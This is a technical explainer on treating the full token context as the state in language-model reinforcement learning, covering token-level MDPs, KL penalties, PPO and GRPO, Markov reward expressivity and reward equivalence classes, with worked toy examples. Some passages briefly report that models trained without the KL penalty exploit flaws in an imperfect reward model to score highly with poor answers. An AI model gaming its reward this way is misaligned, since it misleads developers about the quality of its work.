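# The full token context as state in language-model reinforcement learning

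## What does it mean to treat the whole context as the state?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, either to make their answers more helpful or to have them solve more problems in mathematics and programming. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state describes the situation in which the model picks each token. It is usually the whole context, also called the prefix, which consists of the prompt and every token the model has written so far.

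The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, each describing a situation, and a set of actions available to a decision-maker. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which for a language model usually means a whole response, and the goal of training is a policy with a high expected return. Many applications outside language shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but work on language models generally sets that factor to 1 so that a reward at the end of a long answer counts in full.

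A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, earlier events add nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. A thrown ball's position is not a Markov state, because two balls at the same point may be moving in different directions. For text, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a model that has just written "brown" and may go on to write "fox". The token "brown" alone holds too little of the history to be a Markov state, so they use everything in the model's context window as the state. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also states that, for any model with a limited window, the full window is Markov but the latest token alone is not. Treating the whole context as the state satisfies the Markov condition by construction.

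### The token-level MDP

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the initial state as a prompt x drawn during training. At step t, the state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The available actions are therefore the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000. The transition appends the chosen token to the context. After a special end-of-response token, the process enters an absorbing state, where it stays and receives no further reward. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, also end the process when the response reaches a maximum length.

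The transition is deterministic and known, because the next context is the current context with the new token appended. A robot that pushes a box, by contrast, has to learn where the box will go. The only randomness comes from the policy, which is the language model itself, since it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a complete response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the context before it.

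The toy example used throughout is small enough to work out by hand. It has one prompt, x, and a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. Every response stops at the length limit of two tokens, so the example needs no end token. The return is 1 if the two tokens in the response differ and 0 if they match.

The contexts that can grow from a prompt form a prefix tree. In the toy example, the root x branches to xa and xb, xa branches to xaa and xab, and xb branches to xba and xbb. In three of these seven contexts the model still has a token to write, and the other four contain finished responses. Every context except the root has exactly one parent, which is the same context without its last token, so branches never rejoin. The responses ab and ba, for example, sit on separate leaves even though they contain the same tokens and earn the same return. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) use a tree of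 this kind in a proof in *DPO Meets PPO*. With A tokens in the vocabulary and responses of length H, the tree has A^H leaves, or about 10^45 for a vocabulary of 32,000 and responses of only ten tokens.

### Where the reward enters

In most training of this kind, the main reward is an outcome reward, a single score r(x, y) for the finished response. This score may come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons between answers, or from an automatic check that the final number is right or that a program passes its tests. The token-level MDP requires a reward at every step, so the standard solution is to give every token except the last a reward of 0 and assign the whole score to the last token. Han and Hu point out that the expected sum of token rewards then equals the expected score of the response, so the step-by-step problem has the same objective as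 the original one. In the toy example, the first token always gets a reward of 0. The second gets 1 if it is b in context xa or a in context xb, and 0 otherwise. Many other token rewards would add up to the same returns.

There is usually a second term. Training starts from a model that already writes well, and developers keep a frozen copy of it as the reference policy, π_ref. Departing from π_ref costs something. Without such a cost, as Zhong and colleagues note, a model tends to exploit the flaws of an imperfect reward model, collecting high scores for poor answers. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, add that the text itself becomes less coherent. The penalty for writing token a_t in context s_t is

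β log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ),

where π is the model in training and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities of the tokens multiply, their logarithms add, and the charges over a response sum to β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Averaged over the model's own responses, this sum is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to π_ref, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

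So the two terms arrive on different schedules: the outcome reward once, at the end, and the penalty at every token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the combined token reward as a formula with two cases:

r(s_t, a_t) = β log π_ref(a_t|s_t), if the response continues after a_t;

r(s_t, a_t) = r(x, y) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t), if a_t ends the response.

Only half of the penalty appears here. The other half, −β log π(a_t|s_t), enters their objective as a separate bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Zhong and colleagues instead subtract the whole penalty at each token. The two objectives are the same because the average of −log π under π is the entropy, but the individual token rewards differ.

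In the toy example, suppose π_ref gives each token probability 1/2 and β = 1. Under the two-case formula, the first token of the response ab gets a reward of log(1/2), about −0.693, and the second gets 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. Suppose instead that the whole penalty is applied at each token, and that the model still chooses the first token with equal probabilities but has learned to write b after a with probability 0.9. The first token then gets 0, because the model's probability for it still matches π_ref, and the second gets 1 − log(0.9/0.5), about 0.412.

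### The response as a single action

Much of the theory of training on human preferences uses a simpler setup, in which the prompt is the only state, the entire response is one action, and the reward follows immediately. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. In the toy example, it means one choice among four responses, whereas the token-level MDP has three contexts with two choices each. Both setups cover the same distributions over responses, but only the token-level MDP treats partial responses as states, which allows a training method to assign them values or reward a single token. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that partial responses are an unnecessary complication when the only genuine reward comes at the end, and in their experiments on human-preference training the single-action version performed as well with less computation. Zhong and colleagues prove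 that, under a mild assumption about how concentrated a strong model's choices are, a learner given a reward for each token can find the best response from far fewer samples than one given only the total. The two results are compatible, because the theorem assumes informative token rewards and Ahmadian and colleagues consider the case where these are missing. Rafailov and colleagues observe that common practice mixes the setups, using a reward model that scores whole responses and an optimiser that works token by token.

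### Two training methods

That optimiser has often been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses contexts directly as states. Alongside the language model, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each context, which is the return the current policy can expect from that context onwards. A token's advantage is the value after the token minus the value before it, plus any reward for the token. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage, while a clipping rule removes the incentive to change these probabilities by a large amount in one update.

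The toy model from above writes b after a with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses evenly. Without the penalty, the value of xa is 0.9, the value of xb is 0.5, and the value of x is their average, 0.7. Writing a first has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, because it leads to a context that the model usually continues correctly. If the model then writes a second a, that token has an advantage of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. With exact values, all the blame for the bad response aa therefore falls on its second token.

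*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. A critic is typically about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train well when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and scores each one. It subtracts the group's mean score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives the result to every token of the response as its advantage. The penalty for leaving π_ref is a separate term in the training loss and does not affect these advantages. In a large group from the same toy model, the mean is about 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.46. Both tokens of aa receive about −1.5, even though the first was a good choice, and both tokens of ab receive about +0.65. Since the successful ab is nine times as common as aa under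 this policy, the opening token a still receives a positive advantage on average, but this signal is much noisier than one based on an exact value.

The state is the same in GRPO. The probability of each token still depends on the whole context, but the method does not separately estimate how promising each context is. The two methods also differ less in practice than the toy comparison suggests, because PPO does not have exact values and estimates advantages with a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the estimate relies on the critic's values for neighbouring contexts, as in the calculation above. At λ = 1 it is the final return minus the value of the context in which the model wrote the token, so the opening a of a failed aa gets −0.7 after all. Ahmadian and colleagues compared several settings and found that reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1.

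Chen and colleagues then tested how accurately critics estimate value. They took about 5,000 partial solutions to about 1,000 mathematics problems and estimated the true value of each by sampling 20 fresh continuations. On problems it had not yet been trained on, the better of two PPO critics had an average error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for GRPO's single average for the whole prompt. Training the critic on the same problems reduced its error only to 0.152. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the policy stayed frozen during the test, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems. In this setting, at least, a critic given the full context produced nearly the same estimate for every context of a given prompt.

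### The best policy under the penalty

PPO and GRPO are ways of searching. When the objective is outcome reward minus penalty, a formula gives the policy that the search would find if it had unlimited capacity and data:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent form of the formula for the best policy, π*. This policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Using the formula to replace r(x, y) in the objective shows why this policy is the best. For any policy π, the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. The first term is the same for every policy,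 and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

In the toy example, with π_ref uniform and β = 1, every response starts with probability 0.25. The factor is e for ab and ba, and 1 for aa and bb, so the products are 0.680 and 0.25. Summing over the four responses gives Z(x) = 1.859, and dividing by it gives probabilities of about 0.366 each for ab and ba and 0.134 each for aa and bb. Even the best policy fails 27% of the time, because at this β, further improvement would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

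Working backwards from the leaves of the token-level MDP gives the same answer. The soft value of a context is the highest expected return, after subtracting the penalty, that any policy can achieve from there. At xa it is log(0.5 × e + 0.5 × 1), about 0.620, and by symmetry xb has the same value. By Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best token policy, the probability of b after a is then 0.5 × exp(1 − 0.620), about 0.731. The two possible first tokens lead to equally good contexts, so each keeps its reference probability of 0.5, and the probability of ab is 0.5 × 0.731, again about 0.366.

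The best policy depends on β. At β = 10 the probability of ab is only 0.26, barely above its starting value, and at β = 0.1 ab and ba each have a probability of almost 0.5. Some recent training recipes remove the penalty, including those for the open model OLMo 3 and Mistral AI's Magistral, according to Wang and colleagues. With β at zero, the objective no longer has a single best policy, because always writing ab, always writing ba and any mixture of the two all earn a return of 1. Which of these a training run reaches depends on the starting model and the responses the run happens to sample.

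## Is the Markov property still an assumption when the state is the full history?

The value and advantage calculations above treat contexts as Markov states. When the state is the full context, the Markov property follows from the definition of the state, whatever process produces the text. For most other choices of state, it would be an assumption about the world that data could refute.

Take any process in which a decision-maker acts and something happens in response. Let h_t be the complete record up to step t, with every action, observation and reward, and let the state s_t be that record. The Markov property requires

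P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, all earlier events) = P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Since s_t already contains all earlier events, adding them to the condition on the left changes nothing, so the two sides are equal. This holds for any process. A hidden cause, such as a fault in the grading software, may make the outcome uncertain, but it affects both sides equally.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives the condition that a more compact state must meet to be Markov. Let φ be a function that maps each history to a state, possibly discarding detail. The reduced process is Markov if, for every action, all histories that φ maps to the same state give the same probabilities for the next state and reward. In the toy example, φ could keep only the number of tokens written so far. The contexts xa and xb then count as one state, but writing b earns 1 after xa and 0 after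 xb, so two observations are enough to refute the property. If φ keeps everything, no two histories share a state, so the condition compares each history only with itself and no observation can refute it. Even if a grader scored the same response differently on two occasions, the process would still be Markov, because the reward would be random given the context.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the Markov property among the points to settle before applying PPO to language models, and settles them by matching each part of an MDP to a part of text generation. The Markov property holds automatically in this matching because the state is the full history. The deterministic transition does not, because it depends on the model writing every new token itself.

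*ShiQ* (2025) points out that the state already contains the current time step. A policy generally needs this information when a task has a fixed end, because the best action can depend on how many steps are left. In the toy example, the context xa always has one token left to generate.

### Any response score is a Markov reward

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) singles out the reward as the part of the MDP that needs the most care to design, but any score of a finished response can be expressed as a Markov reward. If r(x, y) is such a score and all of it is assigned to the last token, as before, the resulting token reward is Markov because it depends only on the current state and action. It is well defined because every context in the prefix tree has a single parent, so the last context and the last token together determine exactly one response.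 The score could therefore reward a poem for returning to its opening image or penalise an argument for contradicting its first sentence.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a more general version. They start from preferences between histories, including preferences between gambles over histories. Four standard axioms of rational choice guarantee that a utility function u represents such preferences. The reward for a step t after history h can then be the change in utility that the step brings:

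r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with t added. When these changes are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel and leave the utility of the final history minus that of the starting point. Setting u to 0 for every unfinished response and to r(x, y) for every finished one gives the last-token reward again. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial, and they object that such a reward may require more memory than a real agent has. For a response of limited length the objection has less force, since a reward model can take the whole text as input.

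The toy example shows what the full context adds. Suppose the reward for a token could depend only on the token and its position, with reward function f₁ at the first position and f₂ at the second.

| Response | Required return | Sum of token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | f₁(a) + f₂(a) |
| ab | 1 | f₁(a) + f₂(b) |
| ba | 1 | f₁(b) + f₂(a) |
| bb | 0 | f₁(b) + f₂(b) |

The sums for aa and bb together contain all four token rewards, as do the sums for ab and ba, so the two totals must be equal. But the required returns add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so no choice of f₁ and f₂ works. The same equality rules out the weaker requirement that ab and ba both score higher than aa and bb. With contexts as states, the last-token reward produces all four returns. Remembering the first token would be enough in this case, but another score might depend on some other part of the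 response, and the full context is sufficient for all such scores.

### Tasks that a Markov reward cannot express

This small impossibility is an instance of a general result. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to carry out a task and can influence him only through a reward. The environment comes with a fixed, finite set of states, and the reward may depend on the current step but not on earlier history. Policies are deterministic, so each one picks a single action in each state. Alice can state her task in three ways:

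- A set of acceptable policies. The reward expresses it if all acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ among themselves as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared. The expected returns have to follow the ordering.
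- An ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Here the returns of the individual sequences have to follow it.

For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues found cases that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the two acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. Its trajectory version is the toy example with position as the state. In another example, the state records only Bob's location on a grid, and he should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Such cases are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. Their efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, finds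 a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" leaves history-dependent rewards to later work, and leaves open whether the state would then also have to change to preserve the Markov property. In the token-level MDP, the state already includes the history, and several of the paper's limits on what rewards can express disappear. Every finished response is a separate trajectory with its own last step, so any consistent ordering of responses corresponds to some assignment of scores. The paper's grid task of always moving in the same direction also becomes expressible once the state records past moves, because the reward can then favor paths that never turn.

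For a single prompt, ordering policies mostly reduces to ordering responses, since a deterministic policy always writes the same response. The exception is policies that differ only in contexts they never reach. The toy example has three contexts with two choices each, which makes eight deterministic policies but only four responses. Two of the policies write ab and differ only in what they would write in xb, which neither reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. Abel and colleagues include a case like this, with an unreachable state, and Bowling and colleagues reply that two policies with identical outcomes should count as equally good. The exception is narrower for an actual language model, which gives every token some positive probability and so occasionally reaches every context.

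### Demands that span several responses

Bowling and colleagues trace the example in which the two choices must differ to a fifth axiom, which preferences have to satisfy before a reward can ignore history. Suppose that the same step t comes before either of two continuations, A and B. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ],

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An earlier step may shrink a preference between two continuations but may not reverse it. The toy return breaks this rule, since b is the better continuation after a and the worse one after b. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others removes the problem by constructing a richer state. A context is such a state, because it records the first choice.

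The same remedy works for one of their examples about risk. An agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 1. If Alice cares enough about reducing the variance of the total, she wants the agent to choose 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1. The agent can do this only if its policy has access to the first reward, which the history includes.

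The remedy fails when the two choices belong to different responses. Suppose there are two prompts, x₁ and x₂, each with a one-token answer, and training draws each of them half the time. Alice wants the answers to differ and does not care which prompt gets a and which gets b. If y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, the expected return is

½ r(x₁, y₁) + ½ r(x₂, y₂).

The expected return here has the same additive form as the position-and-token reward. The expected returns of the two acceptable pairs of answers, (a, b) and (b, a), add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable pairs, (a, a) and (b, b), so a reward of this form cannot put both acceptable pairs above both unacceptable ones. Enlarging the state to the full context does not help, because the context for x₂ does not contain the answer to x₁.

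This time the obstacle is independence, one of the four standard axioms, which requires that a preference between two outcomes stay the same whatever else they are mixed with. Alice's preference between a and b as the answer to x₂ changes with the rest of the mixture, because she prefers b when the answer to x₁ is a, and a when it is b.

For example, a developer may want a model to give the same verdict on two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, without knowing which verdict is right. If the developer knew the right verdict, scoring each response separately would be enough. Otherwise, the developer could put both applications in one context and score the pair of verdicts, but this changes the task because the first verdict becomes part of the context for the second. Scoring two separately written verdicts as a pair avoids this problem, but the objective is then no longer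 the expected score of a single response.

Limits on averages raise a similar difficulty. A developer might want the most helpful model that refuses no more than 1% of harmless requests. Whether one more refusal is acceptable then depends on how many others there are, which cannot be determined from a single response. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form, where one expected reward is maximised while another is kept above a threshold, can violate independence. They also cite Csaba Szepesvári's result that combining the two rewards into one does not work in general.

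In one respect, the usual training objective can already express more than a reward alone can. The expected return of a mixture of policies is the average of their separate returns, so no reward makes an even mixture of ab and ba strictly better than both. In the toy example, adding the penalty for leaving π_ref makes the unique best policy give ab and ba the same probability. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It proves that regularised reinforcement learning, in which the objective includes a term for the policy's own probabilities, can express tasks that several other extensions of Markov reward cannot, and that those extensions can express tasks it cannot. The penalty does not solve the problem of the two prompts, because it too is a sum of separate terms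 for each prompt.

### Generality and compactness

Researchers on history-based reinforcement learning used the complete record as the state well before anyone trained language models this way. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, describes both the agent and its environment as functions of the whole history of observations, rewards and actions. His 2014 paper makes no assumption that the environment is Markov or that its rules stay the same over time. The basic equation for the value of an action still holds:

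Q*(h, a) = Σ P(o′, r′ | h, a) [ r′ + γ V*(h′) ].

Q* is the best expected return after taking action a in history h, V* is the best expected return from a history, and γ is the discount factor. The sum is over possible next observations o′ and rewards r′, and h′ is the resulting history. In an ordinary MDP, a state can recur, so the values on the two sides of the equation may depend on each other. Here h′ is always longer than h, so for responses of limited length the calculation can start at the leaves of the prefix tree and work backwards, as it did for the soft values.

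The main argument for using the full history is that one formulation covers every prompt and every way of scoring a response, and nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the past matter. The drawback is the number of possible states. In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also uses complete histories, the set of possible histories is infinite. A length limit makes the number of contexts finite, but still far too large to list.

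Hutter calls the full history "always sufficient but not very useful", because an environment described in terms of entire histories is hard or impossible to learn. He looks for shorter summaries that are still sufficient. The current position is enough against a chess opponent who never changes strategy. Locations at two consecutive moments are enough for moving objects, and a count of each outcome is enough for repeated trials with unknown odds. Calling these summaries Markov is informative because it identifies which parts of the past an agent can ignore. The term gives no such information when the state is the full context. For example, a programming assistant can satisfy the Markov property and still treat two identical files differently because different edits produced them.

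A good summary of the history does not have to be Markov. Hutter (2014) proves that an agent can solve the original problem using an MDP built on summaries, even if they don't predict what happens next, provided that the optimal values depend at least approximately on the summary alone. The Markov property is therefore a poor test of whether a state is useful, since the full context always has it and some adequate summaries do not.

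Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, criticize "history-as-state" and contrast it with "Markov states", although the history is also Markov by the standard definition. They reserve "Markov" for compact states, such as the current code with its error logs or the mathematical results proved so far, and they argue that such states make learning much more efficient.

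*RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) calls the token-level formulation a "degenerate MDP". It argues that the problem becomes a contextual bandit when the state only lists past actions and the reward is split evenly over all tokens. The tokens then make up a single action, and no environment changes as they are written. However, the even split comes from GRPO, not from the choice of state.

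## Which rewards count as the same when only whole responses are scored?

A token reward in the token-level MDP must depend only on the context and the token, so an even split of a response's score over its tokens does not qualify. In the toy example, the opening token a would get 0.5 in the response ab but 0 in aa. Many other divisions do qualify. One assigns the whole score to the last token. Another gives 0.5 for opening with a, 0.5 for then writing b, and −0.5 for then writing a again. Both give ab a return of 1 and aa a return of 0, so data about whole responses cannot distinguish them. Reward functions that a given kind of data cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. For a fixed prompt, a short proof shows exactly what each class contains.

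### Comparisons between responses

Developers usually fit reward models to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) )).

If raters in the toy example follow this model, they prefer ab to aa 73% of the time and choose evenly between ab and ba. These probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x changes none of them. The logarithm of the odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ equals r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so unlimited comparisons would determine every difference between scores for the same prompt, and choosing one response's score would then fix the rest. Two score functions therefore predict the same comparisons exactly when r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x) for some function f.

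Since f can differ between prompts, scores of 3 for an answer to one question and 1 for an answer to another don't show that the first answer is better. The undetermined f can also cause problems when fitting rewards. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, fit rewards with an extra term for the highest objective value any policy could reach under them. Adding f(x) doesn't change comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it raises this value by the average of f(x) over prompts. They therefore consider only rewards that average zero over prompts and responses drawn from a fixed distribution. This is enough for their method, though f(x) can still rise for one prompt and fall for another.

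### Token rewards with the same returns

At the level of tokens, the freedom takes the form of potential-based shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each context, and shaping changes the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the context after token a. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such a change preserves the optimal policies of an MDP. They were studying the extra rewards that designers add to guide a learner, for example for getting closer to a goal, and they traced some well-known failures to extra rewards that did not have this form.

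In the toy example, suppose Φ(xa) = 5 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The opening token a now gets a reward of 5. After it, b gets 1 − 5 = −4 and a second a gets −5. The returns of ab and aa are still 1 and 0, and the rewards for responses that start with b don't change. If a designer added the 5 without subtracting it at the next token, the returns would be 6 for ab, 5 for aa, 1 for ba and 0 for bb, so the wrong response aa would have a higher return than the correct response ba.

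The general claim is that two token rewards r and r′ give the same returns up to a constant for the prompt exactly when they differ by shaping with Φ = 0 at every finished response. To prove one direction, add up the shaped rewards over a response y. The intermediate potentials cancel, as the utilities did in Bowling and colleagues' construction:

Σ r′(s, a) = Σ r(s, a) + Φ(y) − Φ(x) = Σ r(s, a) − Φ(x).

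Every return shifts by the same amount, −Φ(x).

For the other direction, suppose that every response's return under r′ exceeds its return under r by the same constant c. Let D(s) be the sum of the differences r′ − r along the path from the prompt to context s. This sum is well defined because only one path leads to each context. Set Φ(s) = D(s) − c. Moving from s to s′ changes Φ by r′(s, a) − r(s, a), as required. At a finished response D(y) = c, so Φ(y) = 0.

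Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a corresponding result for endless episodes with discounting, where different paths may lead to the same state. They show that the difference between the two returns from a state onwards is the same for every continuation, and they define the state's potential as that difference. The result therefore doesn't depend on the tree, though the tree makes the proof shorter.

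Φ must be zero at finished responses. Without this condition, Φ(s) = D(s) would make any two token rewards on the tree equivalent, including the toy reward and a reward of 0 for everything. Rafailov and colleagues leave the condition out of their definition of equivalent rewards, so the definition, taken literally, puts all rewards in one class. Their main theorem supplies the missing condition by setting the soft value to zero at terminal states.

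Equivalent rewards can still lead to different behaviour during training. After the shaping above, a PPO critic with exact values would lower its value for xa from 0.9 to −4.1, and the advantage of opening with a would stay at 5 − 4.1 − 0.7 = 0.2. With the old values, the critic would give an advantage of 5.2. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates of each action's value. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down learning without changing the optimal policies.

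### How many numbers remain free

Each class has one free number for every unfinished context, namely its potential. The toy example has three unfinished contexts (x, xa and xb) and six token rewards, so three of the six dimensions are free. The other three correspond to quantities that are the same for every reward in the class:

- r(xa, b) − r(xa, a) = 1
- r(xb, a) − r(xb, b) = 1
- r(x, a) + r(xa, b) − r(x, b) − r(xb, a) = 0

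Each line is the difference between the returns of two finished responses. Observing the returns themselves also determines the constant for the prompt, leaving only Φ(xa) and Φ(xb) free.

With a vocabulary of A tokens, each unfinished context has A token rewards and one potential, so the free share is 1/A, or 1/32,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the same count for inferring a reward from behaviour in general MDPs. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. A policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and this leaves n free.

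A share of 1/A is enough to leave the reward of every individual token undetermined. For any one response, a suitable potential can even produce any list of token rewards. For example, setting Φ(xa) = 31 and Φ(x) = 21 makes the two tokens of ab earn 10 and −30. All four returns then fall by 21, so comparing responses would not reveal the change. We therefore cannot tell from data about whole responses which token of ab earned its score, but we can tell that replacing the final b with a would lower the score by 1, because that replacement produces a different finished response.

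### One policy for each class

When the objective includes the penalty for leaving π_ref, every reward in a class has the same best policy. Writing V(s) for the soft value of context s, with V = 0 at finished responses, the formula for the best token policy is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( [ r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) ] / β ).

Taking logarithms gives

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

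The left side is the implicit reward, the token reward that anyone can calculate from a trained model and its reference. The right side is the original reward after shaping with the soft value as the potential. The implicit reward is therefore in the same class as r. Summing over a response cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x).

In the toy example with β = 1, the opening token has an implicit reward of 0 because its probability stays at 0.5. After an opening a, the implicit reward is log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 for b and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620 for a second a. The returns of ab and aa become 0.380 and −0.620, which are their original returns of 1 and 0 minus the prompt's soft value of 0.620.

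This derivation underlies Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues. For any π_ref and any β above zero, every class of rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry model contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). Only one policy π gives a reward of this form in each class. If two policies did, their implicit returns would differ by a constant, so one policy's probability for every response would be the same multiple of the other's. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so that multiple must be 1 and the policies must be identical.

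Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this result to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It takes the implicit returns of the two responses as their scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. The unknown V(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. By Theorem 1, DPO can represent the comparisons produced by any token reward, provided both responses are complete and start from the same prompt.

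Rafailov and colleagues examined the implicit rewards of individual tokens. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer, they changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the altered words stood out, even though the training data compared only whole summaries. They give only a few examples, which they describe as qualitative.

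The result is compatible with the count of free numbers. Comparisons do not determine token rewards, but DPO always selects the member of the class that has the form of an implicit reward. When the real score is given only at the end, an earlier token's implicit reward is the change in soft value it causes. A low implicit reward for "250k" then means that the prospects for the finished summary got worse at that token. A reward that put the whole penalty for the mistake on the last token would predict the same comparisons.

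The overall level of the implicit reward also depends on the form chosen for the reward. Averaged over the reference policy's choices in a context, the implicit reward equals −β times the KL divergence from π_ref to π, so it is negative whenever the two policies differ. In context xa the average is (0.380 − 0.620)/2 = −0.12. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why, during DPO training on the summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell while the gap between them grew. The preferred summaries had become less probable, but this did not mean that their quality had dropped, since comparisons determine only the gap.

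The same cancellation applies to a search that repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial responses, where the score is the reward so far, including the β log π_ref terms, plus the soft value of what could follow. Shaping adds Φ(s) to the accumulated reward at context s and subtracts it from the soft value there, so every reward in the class gives the same ranking. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is also the ranking by probability under π*. In their experiments, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-favoured ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often when the search kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step. When it kept more than five, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often, which they attribute to optimising an imperfect learned reward too far.

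### Rewards and Q-functions

Lemma 1 of the same paper states that each token reward corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, and the reverse. This can appear to contradict the existence of large equivalence classes. A Q-function, however, contains more information than a policy. Rafailov and colleagues define it as

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′).

Given r, Q* can be computed by working backwards from the finished responses. Given Q*, the soft value of each context is V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where the sum is over next tokens a. Subtracting the reference term and V(s′), the soft value of the next context, from Q*(s, a) then gives r(s, a), so two different rewards cannot share a Q-function.

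A policy depends only on differences between Q-values in the same context. The shaping with Φ(xa) = 5 changes the Q-values of b and a in context xa from 0.307 and −0.693 to −4.693 and −5.693. The reward and the Q-function have both changed, as the lemma requires, but the difference between the two Q-values is still 1, so the model still writes b with probability 0.731.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal Q-function for some reward. They treat the model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into token probabilities, as Q-values. The conclusion is correct but weak, because it applies to every model, including an untrained one. Adding 5 to all the logits in one context also changes the corresponding reward but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

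Cao and colleagues prove a result that gives the free numbers a concrete meaning. For a given policy that assigns some probability to every action, they show that any choice of value function corresponds to exactly one reward for which that policy is optimal. In the prefix tree, the reward is

r(s, a) = β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + v(s) − v(s′),

where v is any function that is zero at finished responses. Someone could declare that context xa has a soft value of 100, or of −100, and find a reward under which the toy policy remains optimal. The policy reveals how the options in a context compare but gives no information about how good it is to be there.

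### When different data carry the same information

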